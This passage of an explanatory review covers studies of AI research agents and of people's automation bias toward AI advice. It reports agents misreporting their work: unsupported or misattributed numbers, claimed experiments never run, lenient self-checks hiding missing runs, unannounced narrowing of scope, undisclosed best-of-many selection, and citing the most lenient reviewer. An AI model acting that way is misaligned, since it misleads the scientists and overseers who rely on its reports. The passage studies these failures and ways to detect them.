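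Eulig classed a run as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if rerunning the agent's method on its own data reproduced the result, but the agent's explanation contradicted those data or claimed more than the tested conditions supported. The study included 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini models, across four kinds of prompt.

| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
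|---|---|---|
| The open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and a five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The formula for *f* and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background that included a false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

That makes four of 20 and three of eight. The abstract of *Position* on the conference's website gives four of eight for the Gemini models, but the full paper counts one of those four runs as a plain failure because its result did not hold up.

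All three Claude runs on the open question made the same mistake. The agents realised that early light mattered, but they measured the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range instead of a fixed window. At 10 metres from the detector, that share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper burst of early light.

The measure mostly reflected the number of photons. Suppose nearly all of an electron's light arrives over 10 nanoseconds, but one late photon arrives at 100. The first quarter of the range of arrival times is then 25 nanoseconds long and includes the whole burst, however gradual it was. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons as muon events at that distance, so they were more likely to include a late photon. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event had about four photons, the difference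 disappeared. Applying a fixed 1-nanosecond window to the agents' 10-metre data gives 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, the reverse of what the agents had concluded.

All three agents said honestly that their measure worked only at some distances. They were wrong about why it worked.

An agent could reject a claim in its prompt because the data contradicted it, then make a claim that its own data contradicted. In the runs with misleading background, the prompt stated that electrons produce more early light, and all five Claude agents rejected this because their data contradicted it. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and claimed that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. Its own table showed a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons.

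The study shows that this kind of error exists but not how common it is. It covers one simulation, with five Claude runs per prompt, and Eulig alone classified the runs.

### Why the harm comes later

A wrong explanation from the agent may do no damage if it is applied only to the data it came from. It becomes a problem when someone uses it to predict a new case. A physicist who read that electrons have the sharper burst of early light, then sorted particles by their light in the first nanosecond, would get them the wrong way round.

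One of the Gemini runs is close to an example of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the geometry of the light spreads out arrival times more for muons than for electrons, and the spread was larger for muons in its data at 20 and 25 metres. It then proposed counting an event at 10 metres as muon-like if the spread was above 3.79 nanoseconds. But the spread in its own data at 10 metres was 4.27 nanoseconds for muons and 5.98 for electrons, so the rule would preferentially select electrons.

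Someone who applied such a rule months later would see only that the sorting had failed, and might suspect the detector before doubting the agent's explanation. But the study ended with the agents' reports, so it did not examine whether or how anyone used these claims.

A wrong explanation can also hide a discovery. Eulig points out that new physics often appears as a small departure from what a correct theory predicts. Someone relying on the wrong mechanism expects the wrong results and may not notice anything unusual. No later check would reveal the missed discovery, because nobody would know to look for it.

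### Would better scaffolding or outcome scores help?

A scaffold is the software around a language model that writes its prompts, passes on its tool calls and keeps its history. Ríos-García and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude both that better scaffolding alone cannot repair the faults in agents' reasoning and that outcome-based evaluations cannot detect them.

In their statistical analysis of task success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared two simple scaffolds that differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls, and a factor that barely varies will usually explain little. The researchers acknowledge that they left out more elaborate designs, such as separate planners and debates between agents. In addition, all the graphs came from one of the two scaffolds, so the graphs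 cannot show whether scaffolding changes how an agent treats evidence.

Another experiment supports the claim better. The researchers put part of an earlier, successful run into an agent's history and let the agent continue from there. When the task was to train a program to predict material properties, one or two good steps raised the success rate above its usual level. On tasks involving spectra, ions and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps, so they evidently did not learn from a good start how to finish well. Still, giving an agent good steps is different from making it respond to a contradiction, as protocols that force belief updates try to do.

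Eulig's five-step procedure was itself a modest scaffold, since it required a section headed "What could be wrong". With it, the number of Claude runs with a wrong mechanism fell from three of five to none, partly because four of the five agents switched from arrival times to photon counts or a statistical classifier and offered no explanation that could be wrong. Both Gemini models gave wrong explanations under the same procedure. The procedure also fixed the distances that agents had to test, so the extra steps may not account for the whole effect. Scaffolding can evidently change what agents do, but in this example it did not reliably improve their reasoning.

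Testing a claim under new conditions can distinguish sound reasoning from luck, which marking a single outcome right or wrong can't do. Eulig proposes turning an agent's explanation into a prediction for a setting the agent did not use to justify it, then running the simulation there. This check flagged four of the seven wrong mechanisms. Catching the other three required a second check, recomputing a good measure, which only someone who already knew that measure could do. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so their perfect combined score is weak evidence of how they would do on new cases.

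Outcome scores can also reveal unreliable work when agents repeat a task. When agents had to identify molecules from their spectra or identify the ions in a solution, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. The researchers' claim therefore holds for a single score under a single set of conditions, but not for outcome testing in general.

Their three models date from September 2025 or earlier. If the faults come from the underlying model, as they argue, newer models could have fewer of them. But Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than all three, still produced four of Eulig's seven wrong mechanisms.

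### Failures reported as successes

Some results are contradicted by the agent's own data. In the Gemini run that Eulig classed as a plain failure, the agent claimed that its measure separated muons from electrons almost completely at 10 metres. Eulig recalculated the separation from the agent's data and got 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent also claimed that the separation was greatest at short distances, but its runs gave a higher value, 0.68, at 15 metres.

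Agents running machine-learning experiments have also described degenerate outputs, such as zero error or results obtained with a dummy reward signal, as successful validation of a hypothesis. An average prediction error of exactly zero on a difficult task nearly always means that the test was broken, for instance because the program compared a file with itself. In another case, an agent went on to test its hypothesis even though the baseline system performed 95% below published benchmarks, so beating that baseline would not have shown that the new method worked.

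Mistakes like these should be easier to catch than a wrong mechanism, because the output itself contains signs of them. Someone who knows the field would be suspicious of a perfect score, like the impossible accuracies that The AI Scientist-v2 reported in Shah's test. But that person may not see the score if the report includes only the conclusion that the experiment confirmed the hypothesis.

### The comparison with human scientists

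Human scientists also defend favoured hypotheses, explain away awkward results and generalise too soon. High error rates are a reason not to replace scientists with agents only if scientists make fewer errors on the same work, and these three studies offer little evidence on that. All 102 statements in the accuracy test came from Kosmos, and agents produced all 28 of Eulig's runs. Ríos-García and colleagues compare agents with ideals of good inquiry, such as the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. They write that a human practitioner would adapt the style of reasoning to the task, but they infer this from what each task rewards.

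The closest to a direct comparison between agents and scientists is a single case. Kosmos analysed data on cooled mice that a human team had already studied, and both concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out that the brains were making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues do not regard that conclusion as definitive, because the data recorded how much of each substance was present but not how fast the brain was making it. The agent claimed more than the scientists had, but one example chosen by the developer can't establish a general difference. A fair test would give scientists and agents the same data, tools and time, and have judges rate their conclusions without knowing who wrote them.

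Ríos-García and colleagues also argue that peer review, replication and the risk to a scientist's reputation help keep human bias in check, and that agents face no such constraints. An agent's paper can go through peer review too, but the reviewers may see only the report and not the contradictions in the trace.

Replication may also be a weaker safeguard when the same agent does it. Scientists often favour different hypotheses and have reason to look for faults in each other's work. Three of the five Claude agents that received the open question independently made the same mistake about early light, so a second run could easily have seemed to confirm the first.

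## Unsupported claims in the agent's written report

Most people who act on an agent's work see only its report. They could ask a human analyst where a figure came from, but they often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind an agent's report, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication*. An expert may notice an implausible mechanism in the text but can't tell from the report alone that an ordinary-looking number came from the wrong experiment.

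Suppose an agent reports that a new image classifier averages 84.1% accuracy over ten training runs. Any of four defects could underlie that claim.

| Defect | What happened |
|---|---|
| Work claimed but never done | The agent did only nine runs |
| Number with no source | Nothing in the agent's files gives 84.1% or a way to calculate it |
| Misattributed number | 84.1% is the accuracy of an older classifier that the agent also tested |
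| Selected result | The agent did 40 runs, averaged the best ten and did not mention the other 30 |

A claim in an agent's report reads the same whether or not anything supports it. Unsupported claims include citations to papers that do not exist and numbers with no source. Studies of these defects compare reports with the files behind them, but do not examine whether the reports affected anyone's decision.

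### Fifteen problems set by scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed the research problems from their own unpublished ideas. The problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and about half are exploratory. One exploratory problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

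Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification that spelled out every condition the judge would apply. It had internet access and no time limit. When it stopped, the researchers restarted it so that it could review its own work, for up to five rounds. A judge built on GPT-6 Astra, which also powered one of the nine agents, then graded each paper four times against three conditions:

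- **Integrity:** the paper matches the code and logs, and makes no claim that they contradict.
- **Completeness:** the submission contains everything the task required, such as a plan written before the evaluation and a log of each run.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the standard that the scientist set.

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one was complete, and none met the scientist's standard.

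| Agent's model | Papers that passed on integrity | Average share of integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 15 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 15 | 54.4% |

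A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 failures include some small slips. One paper claimed ten random seeds when the agent had used nine, and another claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. If a paper needs to pass only 90% of the items, the top three agents' totals of passing papers rise to 13, 9 and 9. The other six agents still have none, because they failed a third or more of the items on average.

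The most common problem, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and the code. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into a program and presented as calculated. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed all 540 of the judge's gradings and found the same pattern. Items on whether the code matched the paper failed 52% of the time, items on whether numbers could be traced failed 38% of the time, and items on typed-in values or borrowed code failed about 1% of the time.

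Neither study ran the same test on papers by human scientists, which also contain reporting errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of psychology papers that found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them. That check looked only for contradictions within each paper, so the two failure rates are not comparable.

### How agents come to claim work they have not done

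Lee and colleagues read a random sample of 64 traces and found three recurring behaviours. In 58 traces, the agent checked its own work too leniently, for instance by treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement and noted the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced required work without permission, using fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal.

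An agent running on Claude Fable 5 shows how a lenient check can hide missing work.

1. The agent planned to test four families of kernels, a type of mathematical function, at two settings, 6 and 7.
2. Its program for launching experiments included the four families only at setting 7.
3. It wrote a second program to check that all the experiments had finished, and this program took its list of experiments from the launcher.
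4. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The four experiments at setting 6 had never started.

The agent kept trusting this check in its later reviews. The count looked right each time because the launcher and the check used the same faulty list. A comparison with the original plan would have exposed the gap at once.

An agent can fail to backtrack and still write an accurate report. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method did worse than the existing one, both when fitted to the full dataset and on all three materials it had set aside to test whether the method transferred. After many attempts to improve the method, it wrote the paper around these results and reported the limitations. The work fell short of what the scientist wanted, but a reader would have known that. Reducing the scope of the work is more dangerous, because the report becomes false if it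 still describes the original plan.

These counts do not establish that the behaviours caused the failures. Every paper in the benchmark failed at least one condition, so Lee and colleagues had no fully successful runs to check for the same behaviours.

### Where the unsupported numbers come from

A number that contradicts the evidence could be invented, or it could be a real result put in the wrong place. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand against the agent's files.

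| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A recorded result gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else, such as another run, metric or experiment | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but were attributed to the wrong source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had certified, and correcting for this lowers the estimated wrong-source share to 81%. The corrected figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results were unsupported.

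One of the papers reported relative errors of "0.045 vs. 0.026" in a comparison for its proposed encoder, a component that summarises a physics problem for a neural network. The closest match to 0.045 in the agent's files was 0.0453, but that was a standard deviation, which measures how much the error varies between cases, not how large it is. It also came from a different experiment, where the agent tested a modified version of the method.

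For example, if three runs have errors of 0.300, 0.345 and 0.390, the average error is 0.345 and the standard deviation is 0.045. A report that gives the standard deviation as the average error would understate the error by a factor of almost eight. Someone who searched the files for 0.045 would find it and might conclude that the report was right.

Other papers misreported numbers in similar ways. One credited the proposed method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline, the existing method it was supposed to beat. Another presented the result from a single seed as the average over three seeds.

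Some matches may be coincidences, however. One paper reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain kind, but the only 1.57 in the files was a step's running time in seconds. The agent could have invented the figure. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, so the label "wrong source" doesn't prove that the agent misplaced a real result.

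The better evidence for misattribution is that most of the matches were closely related quantities, such as the same metric for another model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that only a few came from unrelated lines, but they don't give a count for each type. Four in five is probably an upper estimate of the share of unsupported numbers that are real results in the wrong place. Some of the remaining fifth came from earlier papers, and others may be calculations that the agent never saved, so that fifth is not a measure of fabrication.

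Software that inserts each value directly from a labelled results file would help prevent an agent from copying numbers into the wrong sentence, but it would do little to stop an agent from making up experiments.

### Tracing a number to its run

The obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for each reported number, accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also checks whether the number belongs to the result the agent's paper describes. The program uses fixed rules and no language model.

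1. It collects every entry in the machine-written result files that rounds to the reported number. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, since a number in those does not show that an experiment produced it.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each entry, such as a column heading or file name.
3. It changes the last digits of the reported number to make up to ten decoys and scores each decoy in the same way.
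4. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words that label the entry, the score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / ( √|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*| )

The numerator counts the words that the label shares with the text around the number, and the denominator lowers the score of long, general labels that overlap with almost anything. If there are nine words around the number and four in the label, and three are shared, the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32.

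One paper gave the "half-chain entropy" of a quantum system as 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This entry scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. That value matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. A human labeled it "wrong source".

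Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with a plain search and with Claude Opus 5.5 on the 211 numbers that were real claims. Claude received the same excerpts as the human annotators.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 100% | 94% |
| Provenance checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

The checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them were traceable. It certified only 1.3% of a separate set of deliberately wrong values, so it should also stop most invented numbers. But it leaves most of a paper's results unsettled. After the figures are corrected for the makeup of the sample, it certifies about 23% of all the results in a paper and about a third of the traceable ones.

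Most of the numbers that the checker declined to certify were traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in the other), so rejecting every uncertified number would discard more good results than bad ones. The checker often missed traceable numbers because a sentence contained several numbers, or because a vaguely labelled line in a log scored higher than the right entry. It is probably best to combine the checker with Claude Opus 5.5. When both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases, and a person could check the numbers that they did not both accept.

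A certificate also covers only whether the paper matches the saved files. The agent that divided by the wrong number of grid points when comparing weather forecasts saved the inflated forecast errors under labels that appeared correct in the output. A checker of this kind would have certified those values.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers (only four were checked), 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 14% certified, despite its high marks from the judge. The judge had only two or three items on traceable numbers for each paper, so it mostly checked the headline results. The researchers suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 reports those correctly and is less careful with other numbers, but they have not labelled enough of its numbers to confirm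 this.

The two annotators were members of the research team but worked without seeing the checker's verdicts. After the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules, the two agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both had labelled. All the papers came from one benchmark of computational research, so the results may differ for laboratory or clinical reports.

### A second judge

The official judge's integrity verdicts rarely changed when it graded the same paper again, which shows only that the judge is consistent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 papers on integrity, including seven that the official judge had failed. The official judge had passed six, including one that Claude failed.

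The number 114 therefore depends on the judge. Problems were still widespread under the more lenient judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which failed 18 of the 30 papers. Both judges gave the best marks to the agents running on OpenAI's models, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra came first only because it was marking its own company's work.

Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents from its own developer, Anthropic. The share of integrity items it marked as failed was 8.6 percentage points lower than the official judge's for Anthropic's agents, compared with 3.8 points lower for open-weight agents and 2.2 for OpenAI's. With 30 papers, this difference could be due to chance. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which may partly explain why they disagreed.

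No one has established which judge was right where the two disagreed, and the researchers did not ask an expert to settle those items. Inc. Russia reports that scientists agreed with the official judge's view of a paper's scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases, but that figure does not measure agreement on whether a paper matches its logs.

### Four tests of two research systems

Selectively reported results are harder to find, because each number can be correct and traceable to the right run, and the problem is in what the report leaves out. *The more you automate, the less you see* describes Shah and his colleagues' tests of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, including one for this kind of selection. The researchers invented a classification task so that the systems could not have seen it before. A program had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of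 coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

**Choice of benchmark.** The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets without knowing how hard each one was. Agent Laboratory used the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels until the researchers added the best previous score for each dataset. The easiest fifth of the datasets then made up 47.1% of its choices, up from 18.0%. A reader who saw only the four results might think the method worked well in general.

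**Data leakage.** Machine-learning researchers set some data aside as a test set and use it only to measure the finished program. To check whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 trained on the test set, researchers gave 20% or 30% of its examples the wrong label, so that a program that hadn't trained on them could score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. Scores above these limits came from runs in which the system used only part of the data or created its own. This happened in two of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs and five of The AI Scientist-v2's 20. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change.

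**Choice of metric.** The task had two equally good measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. The researchers added errors that lowered one measure more than the other, then checked which one the systems reported. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead. The researchers found that the systems chose arbitrarily, but saw no sign that they were picking the most favourable measure.

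**Selective reporting.** Both systems make several attempts at a project, and part of the software chooses which one to develop or report. It should base this choice on the training data and a separate validation set, because the test set no longer gives a fair measurement once it has influenced the choice. The researchers took five attempts from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. They changed nothing else.

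| System | Chose the best attempt, original scores | Chose the best attempt, reversed scores | Chose the worst attempt, original scores | Chose the worst attempt, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

"Best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation results. When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the worst attempt about half the time, evidently because that attempt now had the highest test score. The percentages show that test scores influence the choice, but not how often selection changes what a system reports, because real attempts seldom have scores that conflict so sharply.

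### How the best of many tries misleads

When an agent reports the highest test score from several attempts, that score tends to overstate the true accuracy, even if every attempt is equally good. Suppose each attempt produces a program with a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 1,000 questions. The standard deviation of each score is about 1.4 percentage points, since √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) is 0.0145. If the agent makes ten attempts whose chance errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the agent will report about 72.2%. With 50 attempts, the best score will on average be about 3.3 points too high.

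A person can also run many experiments and publish only the best result, but an agent can make dozens of attempts in the time a person needs for one. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates the reported result, and readers can allow for this only if they know how many attempts there were.

Agents have submitted reports that leave out how they selected their results. InnovationEval, an evaluation run by the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether agents can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' account of the evaluation, agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this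 selection only in passing or not at all, although their traces show that they were aware of it. After the evaluators removed the effect of selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

The judge in *Into the Unknown* failed only 5% of the items on selective reporting. Agents may have reported selectively less often there because the instructions warned them about how they had to behave. The judge may also have missed some cases, since finding one requires reconstructing every run the agent made and comparing those runs with the paper.

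Agents can also be selective about criticism. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents worked for up to six days on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers and had to run their drafts through several automatic review tools. The tools flagged many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agents largely failed to fix them. They gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The experts rejected both of the agents' papers, and one wrote that the results seemed to come from choices made after the fact.

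### How much logs and code help

Shah and his colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these problems as a reviewer. For each of the four problems, they gave it 200 research projects, half with the problem and half without. It judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
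|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer's score was close to the 50% that guessing would give. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the flawed projects but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten were flawed, a journal that used this reviewer on 1,000 papers would flag 78 of the 100 flawed papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the warnings would be right.

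The comparison may somewhat overstate how much the logs and code help. Data leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' real work, so the researchers inserted examples by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code and edited the logs to match, which put the evidence where the reviewer would look. Accuracy also improved most for data leakage. But it still rose by 16.5 points for selective reporting, which occurred naturally. The study included no human reviewers, and it did not test logs without code, so it cannot show how much the logs and the code each contributed.

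Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes similar problems in a much larger project, in which 936 agents produced as many studies over 12 weeks and criticised one another's work. When reviews relied on the text alone, agents often overstated null findings (results showing no effect) and overlooked errors in the code. Running the code and data caught flaws that these reviews had missed. Agents also routinely corrected their own early claims in public, and their papers scored higher than recent human ones for matching claims to evidence. Agents' reports are therefore not always overconfident, but even a well-worded one may be based on faulty code.

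Developers of the systems that Shah's team tested have replied that nobody was meant to publish the outputs unchecked. That is reasonable for Agent Laboratory, which lets users give feedback at every stage. It is less convincing for The AI Scientist-v2, which is designed to take research from idea to manuscript without human help and which produced a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop in 2025. The developers are also assuming that a person who checks the output would find the errors. A user who reads only the finished paper has about as little information as Gemini did. To find an undisclosed dataset or 30 missing runs, the user has to open the logs and code that the agent was supposed to save them from reading.

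## How users accept a wrong result and act on it

A user who relies on an agent's report can make a commission error, which is following a false statement, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the agent did not flag it. In the earlier example of contaminated RNA, a biologist makes a commission error by accepting Gene S as a marker, and an omission error by never asking about stray RNA because the report does not mention it.

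Users can accept a wrong result and act on it because of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. (Agents also defer to false tool outputs, as the radiology test showed.) Most experiments on automation bias give people one suggestion at a time, such as a number or a diagnosis. A research agent's report contains hundreds of statements and is much harder to check, so these experiments are only a rough guide to how its readers behave.

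### The effort of objecting

In one of the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers in the US ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the worker marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the values themselves so that they could control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

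Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one, and the extra work evidently made them less willing to object. They let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68%, compared with 66% for the other workers). The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

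Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch errors. If 95 of the 100 numbers in a report are right, a reader who accepts all of them judges 95% of them correctly but catches none of the five errors.

How often the workers judged a wrong value correctly depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the suggested value | Workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
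| A real value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A value that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The second row resembles the misattributed numbers in agents' papers. About a quarter of the workers missed such errors even with the source table on the same screen, and someone reading an agent's report would first have to find the right file. The third row is closer to a wrong method, because the number is in the table and only someone who understands the rules can see that it is the wrong one. Workers generally did not slow down when a value was wrong, spending 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 seconds on right ones.

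Checking an agent's analysis takes far more effort than typing in a number. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

### A favourable view of AI

A week before the task, about 1,200 of the workers filled in a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more of the wrong values and were less accurate overall, although the sceptics rejected more of the right values. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

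The workers' trust did not seem to depend on whether the first values they saw were right. The first three values were all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the rest, but both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven tables. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference either.

People do rely less on an AI tool when its errors are obvious. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

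The bids fell less than the error rates would justify. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen, one attempt would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could. They saw every failure and then a summary of the results, whereas a user who doesn't notice an error has no such reason to trust the agent less next time.

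### Time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI model's predictions. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a real model and had substantial errors for about half of the images.

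The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. If *I* is the person's first estimate, *A* the model's prediction and *F* the person's final estimate, the reliance on the model is

*r* = |*F* − *I*| / ( |*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*| )

An *r* of 0 means the person ignored the prediction, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, *r* is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5.

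Moving an estimate halfway toward a wrong prediction can be enough to change a decision. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Below that level, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. If the true figure in the example is 20%, the pathologist's first estimate was correctly below the limit, but the revised estimate was above it, even though the pathologist did not fully accept the prediction.

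On average, *r* was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The predictions still reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

The results at the 25% limit were less encouraging. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, a participant switched to the model's side of the limit. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues therefore put the rate of automation bias at 7% (38 of 560).

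This figure is hard to interpret. The 560 assessments include some in which the model was right or the participant was already wrong, so the risk must be higher when a person with the right answer sees a wrong prediction. But nobody did a second round without the model, and some of the 38 might have changed their minds anyway, since people's estimates of the same image vary.

Harmful switches were no more common with the countdown than without it, with 19 in each condition. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that time pressure makes the errors larger. People with more professional experience relied on the model less.

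An agent can produce material faster than researchers under a deadline can read it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams had to produce an empirical paper using tools such as Claude Code and ChatGPT. The teams generated more than they could evaluate together, and members' private sessions with the tools made it harder for them to understand one another's work. The pilot did not measure how many errors the teams missed.

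### Fluent and reasoned advice

A language model can support a wrong answer with a well-written argument. A 2025 trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors respond to such advice. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half, chosen at random, had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six.

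All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

| Advice available | Diagnostic reasoning score | Correct leading diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

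After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These are averages across all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the gaps on the flawed ones were about twice as large. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

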